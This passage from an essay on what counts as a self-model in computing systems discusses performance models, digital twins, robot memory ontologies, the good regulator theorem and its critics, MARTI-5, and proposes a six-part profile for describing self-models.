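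The failure at 8 times the standard load occurred because Huber's model did not include the performance of the load balancer, which distributes requests among the application servers. The load balancer was saturated at more than 5,500 sessions a second, and recalibrating the estimates for the other components would not have revealed this. Huber says that adding the load balancer to the model would be easy, although the model would then only show that the system could use at most four servers. That would still have been more useful than a recommendation that had almost no effect.

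Spinner later reduced the manual work. In a distributed version of the same benchmark, software created 85.5% of the model's 1,739 elements, including all 80 estimates of work per request. People created the other 253, most of which described how users behave. They also had to describe the outside suppliers and how the applications in the data centre connect to each other.

Huber's tests show that the model's recommendations usually worked, but not whether simple rules would have done as well. Spinner compared model-based controllers with rules that add or remove resources at fixed thresholds, using the email software Zimbra under realistic loads. The model-based controllers met all their performance targets while using up to 23% less processor capacity and making up to 95% fewer changes to the system. These are best cases, but they are impressive for an application model with only two components,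 the mailbox server and the program that delivers mail. Spinner kept the model coarse because Zimbra is complex and its internal structure is poorly documented.

### Checking the structure as well as the numbers

A digital twin is a model of a physical object that software keeps up to date using sensor data. *The Self-Aware Digital Twin* (Johnsen, 2024) describes SMOL, a programming language for building twins that can also inspect themselves. SMOL can turn the current state of a running program into a knowledge graph, which the program can then query. SMOL builds the parts of the graph that a query needs when the query arrives, so the graph doesn't go out of date between queries.

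Johnsen's main example is a heated house. The program contains simulators for the rooms, walls and heating controllers, and its graph describes how they connect. The simulators can be learned models or sealed commercial software, because SMOL uses only their inputs and outputs. A monitor compares the simulated values with sensor readings. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program searches for better settings or a different simulator.

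That corrects the numbers, but it would not let the program detect a new extension to the house. To detect one, Johnsen uses a second graph that describes the physical house. A "defect query" searches this graph for rooms that have no counterpart in the program. If it finds one, the program creates a simulator for the room, connects it to its neighbours and replaces the heating controller where necessary. It then runs the query again to check that nothing is missing.

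The same kind of query might have caught the missing load balancer in Huber's model, but only if another record of the system had included it. A person or another program still has to keep the description of the house up to date.

### Robot memories

Robots can combine symbols with sensor data in their memories as well as in models of their parts. *Towards an Ontology for Robot Introspection and Metacognition*, by Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, describes memories in which a robot stores the detailed data from an action together with an interpretation of it. For example, a record of how the robot's arm moved may link to the concept of cutting bread. The concept comes from an ontology, so software can search for every time the robot cut something and then retrieve the recorded movements.

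The ontology separates the event from its interpretation. One observer might describe the robot's movement as "cutting bread", while another might describe it differently. Nolte and colleagues compare this to detectives who disagree about which suspect committed a crime. If the robot was actually sawing at a wooden board, software can correct the label without changing the record of the movement.

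Researchers have used these memories to help robots choose settings for their actions and apply earlier experience to new objects. Nolte and colleagues want to extend them to events inside the robot's software, such as queries between programs and the conclusions that result. When many programs communicate at once, the times in a log may not show which answer belongs to which query. The group's ontology therefore includes causal links, so software could trace a wrong conclusion back through the messages that led to it.

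Nolte and colleagues tested whether the extension could represent the answers to nine questions, such as what information an agent has at a given time. This is a reasonable way to evaluate an ontology, but it doesn't show that a robot using one would make fewer mistakes.

### Changing a model from one form to another

The robot memories keep both forms side by side. Lewis and Sarkadi want an agent to be able to convert a learned model into another form when that would help it reason. They start from a standard design for a learning agent, in which one part chooses actions and another, the critic, evaluates the results. They add a reflective layer that contains models of the agent and its surroundings, along with the processes that learn these models and reason with them. The layer follows a loop of learning, reasoning and acting. Giese, Vogel and colleagues (2017) argue in *Architectural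 Concepts for Self-Aware Computing Systems* that engineers should make this loop visible in a system's architecture.

Besides blocking a bad action, the reflective layer can propose several ways to approach a problem, or check whether the agent is stuck and would do better with a different reward. The most advanced version can also rewrite its own models. In Lewis and Sarkadi's example, an agent replaces a simulation with an equation, which might give more precise predictions. The agent could also turn an equation into a simulation to cover behaviour it understands less well.

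Both conversions could be useful in the shop. The queueing formula gives an answer immediately, whereas a simulation often has to run for a long time to be accurate. But the formula assumes that requests arrive at random. If customers reload the page whenever it is slow, delays cause more requests, which cause more delays. A simulation could include this effect, but an agent that replaced the simulation with the formula would lose it, because the formula has no term for reloading.

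Converting numbers into symbols can lose information in a similar way. Suppose the shop's software labels the database "overloaded" whenever its utilisation exceeds 80%. The label is the same at 83.2% utilisation, where the response time is 48 ms, and at 95.7%, where it is 185 ms.

A self-model can also lose structure by storing only an average. The shop normally makes 2.6 database queries per request. If the software stored only that figure, it would predict 104 queries a second and no change in response time as long as the gateway received 40 requests a second. But if checkout's share of those requests rose from 20% to 30%, the database would receive 116 queries a second and the average response would take about 111 ms.

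Lewis and Sarkadi's architecture is a sketch, and they list converting information between symbolic and sub-symbolic forms as an open research problem. The 2026 designs by Yang and by Upreti and colleagues are also untested. The controllers that Huber and Spinner evaluated avoid the general conversion problem because people chose the form of the model in advance and the software only had to fill it in.

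Keeping the original data makes it possible to undo a bad conversion, but a busy system may produce too much to keep. Spinner's monitoring software counts the calls to each service, adds up their durations, and sends only the totals, for example once a minute. Those totals are enough to recalibrate a model, but not to find out why a particular customer had to wait.

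## Whether one definition should cover both kinds

Huber's performance model, the robots' memories and the shop's annotated graph all hold symbols and measurements together, so a definition that accepted only one format would fit half of each. An inclusive definition avoids this by setting conditions on a representation's role and none on its format:

*A self-model is a representation of a system, or of part of it, that the system holds and uses on itself, and whose errors affect what the system does, predicts or reports.*

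The argument for defining it this way has four premises:

1. A representation is a self-model because of its role in the system.
2. Symbolic and sub-symbolic representations can both have that role.
3. Working systems combine the two kinds and translate between them.
4. A narrower definition would overlook self-models that matter, such as those in a network's weights.

No one seems to have published the whole argument, but each premise has supporters. The first premise goes back to Minsky, who defined a model as anything an observer can use to answer questions about something. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani also holds that whether something is a model depends partly on who or what uses it.

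Esterle and Brown support the second premise. They accept causal and logical models of a system as well as statistical and probabilistic ones, and say the choice depends on the system's abilities and resources. Dagstuhl's second definition doesn't mention format, and the organisers explain that they use "model" in a broad sense. Their examples include a queueing model, a regression that relates two of the system's parameters, a machine-learning model that allocates resources, and a description of a policy for adapting. They kept the term broad because each technique strikes a different balance between accuracy and the computation it needs.

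The last of those examples, a policy such as "add a server when utilisation passes 80%", is an instruction. Like source code that a machine runs directly, it is therefore not a self-model.

The third premise is true of combining but much less so of translating, which Lewis and Sarkadi list as an open problem. At most, the premise shows that a definition based on format would be awkward to apply. It doesn't show that one definition should cover both kinds, because things can be combined without sharing a definition, as metal and rubber are in cars.

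*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes a case similar to the fourth premise about "world models", a network's representations of its surroundings. It argues that a definition should cover the strongest sense of "model" used in cognitive science, but that much weaker senses are interesting enough to include. For self-models, the premise is easy to misuse, because calling a network's representation an overlooked self-model already assumes the inclusive definition. A fairer version is that a narrow definition would separate representations that do the same job. The four-legged robot's simulation and the robot arm's neural network both let a robot plan a movement before making it, but only the simulation has an entry for the length of a leg.

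The first two premises therefore carry most of the argument, and most objections are to the first.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

If only the role matters, the definition may cover almost everything. A well-known theorem seems to confirm this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system well has to model it, whether deliberately or as a side effect of improving the regulator. The shop's software regulates part of the shop when it decides how many copies of search to run. If it does this well, it seems to follow that the shop contains a model of itself.

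The theorem concerns a system with states *S*, a regulator with actions *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Suppose that half the shop's evenings are quiet and half are busy, with these outcomes:

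| Evening | Two copies of search | Three copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | On target | On target | Wasteful |
| Busy | Slow | Slow | On target |

If the software always runs two copies, the shop is on target on half the evenings and slow on the others, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If it runs two copies on quiet evenings and four on busy ones, the shop is always on target and the entropy is zero.

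According to the theorem, the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*). In the example, *h* turns "quiet" into two copies and "busy" into four. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that, in some state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. It could then take the action with the more common outcome more often. That would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy.
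3. An optimal regulator's entropy is already as low as possible, so the supposition must be false. In each state, all the actions it takes lead to the same outcome.
4. The regulator can therefore keep one of those actions for each state and drop the others without changing any outcome. Its actions are then a function of the state.

Software that chose at random between two and three copies on quiet evenings would work just as well, but its actions would not be a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators need not be models and call them unnecessarily complex. Despite its title, the paper doesn't show that *every* good regulator is a model.

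The theorem's notion of a model is also extremely weak. Software that shut the shop down every evening would produce the same outcome every time, so the entropy of the outcome would be zero. The software would count as a model of the shop because its action is technically a function of the shop's state, even though it is the same in every state. Thobani gives the example of a golfer on ground that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at an angle of 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and by the theorem's standard it models the location of the hole.

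Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state directly, so a regulator that received the word "busy" and repeated it would count as a model. Wentworth fixes this fault, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the fixed version to outcomes that are partly random. Wentworth's version still shows only that a simple optimal regulator behaves *as if* it had first worked out the state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* finds the original theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are unlikely to hold in practice.

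Wentworth also sets out four conditions under which a regulator really must keep a model:

- It has to make the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so it has to store something from the first stage until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so it stores as little as it can.
- The later information can set it many different problems. For any two different conclusions about the system, at least one of these problems calls for different decisions.

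Suppose the shop's software examines the database every afternoon and keeps a note of what it finds. In the evening, it may have to decide whether to switch to the standby, start a backup or accept an unusually large order, and it doesn't know in advance which. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the smallest note that always leads to the best choice is equivalent to a list of probabilities, one for each condition the database could be in.

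Wentworth's result requires only that the note be *equivalent* to that list, so the software could store percentages, sentences or a pattern of activations. This version of the theorem comes closest to proving that regulators need models, and it puts no condition on the models' format.

### Doorstops, springs and thermostats

A more recent theorem covers all good regulators, but treats a model as something an observer attributes to a system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) have an observer decide which combined states of an agent and its environment are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good states that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. For each state of the agent, the observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that set, and treat the list as the agent's belief.

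Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 24°C and on at 20°C. Once this cycle is running, the room is between 20°C and 23°C whenever the heater is on, and between 21°C and 24°C whenever it is off. An observer can therefore treat a thermostat whose heater is on as believing that the room is between 20°C and 23°C. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed this way change consistently as new readings arrive.

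Some of these beliefs are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and doubt that anyone should take the doorstop's model seriously.

Under their theorem, an animal that keeps its own temperature steady counts as having a model of its *environment*, so the theorem doesn't imply that every self-regulating system has a self-model. An observer could instead treat the brain as the agent and the rest of the body as its environment. The model would then be about part of the animal, but the animal might still not use it.

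Thobani objects that these theorems don't require anything to use the model. Control theorists have a stricter result, the Internal Model Principle, in which each state of the environment corresponds to a different state of the controller. A bicycle's suspension spring meets even this standard, because it has a different length for each height of the ground under the wheel. However, the bicycle doesn't use the length to predict anything, and nobody could run the spring by itself to find out the height of the ground ahead. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that someone or something can use to guide behaviour.

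The inclusive definition excludes the doorstop, the spring and the fixed putter because it requires a self-model to be something that is used and that can be wrong. It would also exclude a spring in a robot's leg. That spring shortens when the robot picks up a heavy load but, like a chip's temperature, it can't be wrong about anything.

The definition still includes the phone's moisture flag, which Thobani's standard may exclude. Thobani holds that every genuine model is a representation, but not that every representation is a model. The flag represents the port as wet but predicts almost nothing, so it might be a self-representation without being a self-model. People also ordinarily expect a model to stand in for the real thing, as when the four-legged robot tries out a gait in simulation. But requiring prediction would not raise the threshold by much, because the shop's alarm program is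 barely more sophisticated than the flag and still uses its mean to predict the next query time.

### What an outsider can decode

A related worry is that an outsider can find a model of almost anything in a system with enough internal states. If an engineer records 1,000 values from a server's memory on each of 100 days, they can almost always find a single weighted sum of those values that exactly matches the winning lottery number on every day, because there are far more values than days.

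The formula would fail on day 101, so testing it on new data would expose the mistake. Other cases are harder to detect. If the server's memory gradually fills up, a formula might correctly estimate how long the server has been running, even on new data. The server's memory use does contain that information, but the information isn't part of a self-model if none of the server's software uses it.

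Thobani gives an extreme example of the worry, using a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it into the sea, and radiation from the rock acts as a clock that is never in the same state twice. An observer can put all the rock's states that coincide with high waves into one group and the rest into another, so that the group containing the rock's current state always matches the current wave. But the rock can't help anyone predict the waves, because the observer has to know about the waves to sort the states, and a complete list of the states in each group would be infinitely long.

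Virgo and colleagues accept that models depend partly on the observer, who chooses what to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. They add that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

The inclusive definition requires the system itself to use the model, which leaves observers much less freedom to decide what counts as a self-model. Researchers can test for use by intervening, but they still have to decide where the system ends, and people can reasonably disagree about that, as with the thermostat and the heated house.

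Symbolic self-models have the same problem, although it is easier to overlook. The word "database" in the shop's graph refers to a particular machine only because the software connects the word to that machine's address. If someone swapped the addresses behind "database" and "standby", the graph would look the same, but many of its statements would be false.

### Whether a self-model has to be readable

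Schubert's requirement that self-knowledge be readable has practical benefits. For example, an agent giving medical advice could tell its users the assumptions behind its answers. But Schubert presents the requirement as part of a deliberately strong notion, not as the minimum for any self-model.

Landauer claims that highly autonomous machines will need symbol systems to be as flexible as people will expect. If so, a self-model without symbols would be too limited for such machines, but it could still be a self-model.

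Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, draw a sharper contrast between explicit self-models and anything a neural network might contain. Their program learns to play the video games Pong and Breakout from the 128 bytes of the game console's memory. Nobody tells it which byte records the position of its own paddle, so it has to work this out:

1. It selects the 10% of values that change most actively.
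2. For each of these, it measures how much easier the next value is to predict when it takes its own last action into account.
3. After several thousand predictions, it keeps the values for which this advantage averages at least 1 bit, and treats them as part of itself. It discards the others.

The advantage is the pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [*P*(next value | current value, action) / *P*(next value | current value)]

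A score of 1 bit means that knowing the action doubles the probability the program gives to the value that actually comes next. For example, if the program gives the paddle's next position a probability of 0.4 without the action and 0.9 with it, the score is log₂(0.9 / 0.4), or about 1.17 bits. The opponent's paddle hardly responds to the program's actions, so its score is close to zero.

MARTI-5 then uses what it has found to choose an action. One group of modules predicts the most desirable next situation, including where the program's own paddle should be. A second group votes for the action most likely to move the paddle there.

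After 50,000 games, MARTI-5 lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points. An earlier version that couldn't separate itself from its surroundings lost by 15.8, and humans lost by 3. At Breakout, MARTI-5 averaged 50 points to the humans' 31. Although nobody had built a self-model into DQN, a well-known neural network from 2015, it won at Pong by 20 points and scored 168 at Breakout.

Pivovarov and Shumsky don't rule out that such networks represent themselves, but they argue that any such representation would be an "emergent by-product", spread across the network's activations and extremely difficult to identify. This may well be true, but a representation's role doesn't depend on where it came from or how easily people can find it. An encrypted knowledge graph would also be hard for an outsider to identify, but software with the key could still use it.

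They also argue that a system can learn to separate itself from its surroundings only if its own state appears in its input. Game-playing programs and robots meet this condition, but the training data of most language models contains no consistent signal of something the model controls. That is a fair point about text written by other people, but when a language model answers a question, each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so it controls part of its input. Claude's ability to disown an inserted word suggests that some models can use this control.

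Their third argument is that a standard network has no dedicated machinery for maintaining a boundary between itself and the world, and no built-in incentive to do so. This argument is more relevant to the definition, because a network that never used information about itself would not have a self-model. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network uses such information, and the answer may differ between networks.

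Defining self-models by format makes MARTI-5 hard to classify. Pivovarov and Shumsky call its self-model symbolic, and the program does convert its input into letters. But it predicts by counting how often one letter has followed another, so its self-model is partly a statistical summary.

### Graphs, averages and the questions they can answer

Another objection is that a graph and a running average are too different to share a name. Suppose an engineer adds to the shop's graph that the standby is in Leeds and that Leeds will have a power cut on Tuesday. With a rule that machines need power, the software can infer that the standby will be unavailable then. Schubert requires this kind of reasoning of an explicitly self-aware agent. The average query time can't support such an inference, because it contains nothing that can be linked to a fact about Leeds.

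The difference is real, but it doesn't match the division between symbolic and sub-symbolic representations. The phone's moisture flag is a symbol with two named values, and the phone uses it for a single decision. The robot arm's network consists of learned weights, yet the robot can query it about any point in space and any combination of joint angles, including ones it has never tried. A language model also consists of learned weights, and it could draw the conclusion about Leeds if its prompt contained the relevant facts.

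The two kinds also fail in similar ways. A graph from last Sunday and an average from last month can both be out of date. Either can describe copy 7 of the search service but be read by copy 12, and either can be accurate but have no influence on the system. A shared term helps people who work on one kind learn from those who work on the other, which would have been useful in 2011, when Lewis and colleagues found little contact between the fields.

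### Claims of self-awareness

A broad term can mislead people outside those fields, because few of them would take a phone's "self-model" to mean a record of moisture in its charging port. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) says people sometimes cite Conant and Ashby's theorem to support machine consciousness. They reason that a system needs an internal model to regulate its environment well, and that having such a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. The paper replies that the theorem concerns what regulation requires, not what is sufficient for consciousness. It notes that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, yet nobody concludes that the thermostat is conscious.

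The broad term could also obscure a distinction that matters to designers, between a system that tracks its needs and one that also represents the fact that it has internal states. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes a controller that has emotion-like states but avoids the features that major theories associate with consciousness. A low battery might make a robot more inclined to look for a charger, but the controller must not represent itself as having internal states. A separate module may print "fear=0.8" for people to read, but feeding that report back into the robot's decisions would risk breaking this restriction.

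Borotschnig writes that emotion-like control in this sense does not imply a self-model. Under the inclusive definition, however, the robot's record of its battery charge is a small self-model. Someone who knew only that the robot had a self-model might conclude that it broke Borotschnig's rule.

Under the inclusive definition, readers may conclude too much when told that a system has a self-model, but narrower definitions don't prevent this. Researchers already call some server software "self-aware" under definitions that require far more than a single stored value. Saying what the self-model represents does more to prevent misunderstanding. Readers are likely to conclude far less from "the robot has a self-model of its battery level" than from "the robot has a self-model".

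### A narrow term, two terms or a profile

One alternative is to reserve "self-model" for descriptions that a system can look up, state and reason with. People could then check a claim that a system has a self-model by asking to see the description. But they would need another word for the networks that robots use to plan their movements, and the definition would rule out self-models in a neural network's weights before anyone had run an experiment.

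Another option is to use two terms. Bellman and colleagues already distinguish strong from weak self-modelling, and "explicit" and "implicit" self-models are another pair. This works well when cases fall into two clear groups. MARTI-5 doesn't fit neatly into either, because engineers can read its letters and counts but the program can't report them. If the terms referred to format, the shop's annotated graph would need both.

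The third option is to keep one inclusive term and describe each self-model with a profile of six entries:

- Target: which components, states, behaviour, abilities or goals it represents.
- Format: whether it consists of symbols, statistics, learned weights, activations or a mixture.
- Detail: how much of the target it covers, and how finely.
- Access: whether the system can look up and state the contents or can only act on them.
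- Updating: when and how it changes.
- Use: what the system does with it.

This seems the best of the three, because the entries can vary independently and neither a narrow term nor a pair of terms can express that. Its main drawback is that people may repeat the term and leave out the profile. The table gives profiles for five of the systems described so far:

| System | Target | Format | Detail | Access | Updating | Use |
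|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow and the web service it manages, taken as one system | Clients, server groups and connections | Named parts and links, with measurements | Whole service, but not the code inside each part | Software can look up each part and its values | Probes continually update the values | Choosing repairs |
| The shop's alarm program | Usual time for a database query | A mean and a standard deviation | Two numbers | Software can look up and report both | After every query | Raising an alarm |
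| Robot arm that learned its shape from cameras | Space the arm occupies | Learned weights | Whole arm, with no separate entries for its parts | Robot can query any point, but can't look up a length | By further training | Planning paths around obstacles |
| MARTI-5 | Position of its own paddle | Letters and tables of counts | One feature of the game | Engineers can read it; the program can only act on it | Continuously during play | Choosing a move |
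| Claude, when someone inserts a word into its answer | What it was about to say | Activations | At least one word | Affects its answer, but may not be open to direct look-up | As it processes text | Accepting or disowning the word |

The other entries for these self-models are hard to predict from their format. The alarm program's two numbers are easier to look up and report than MARTI-5's letters. The robot arm's weights cover its whole body, while Claude's activations may represent only a word.

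The profile doesn't include accuracy. If someone bent the robot's arm, every entry in its row would stay the same, but the robot might start hitting obstacles that its network predicted it would miss. Researchers have to measure accuracy separately, and again whenever the system changes.
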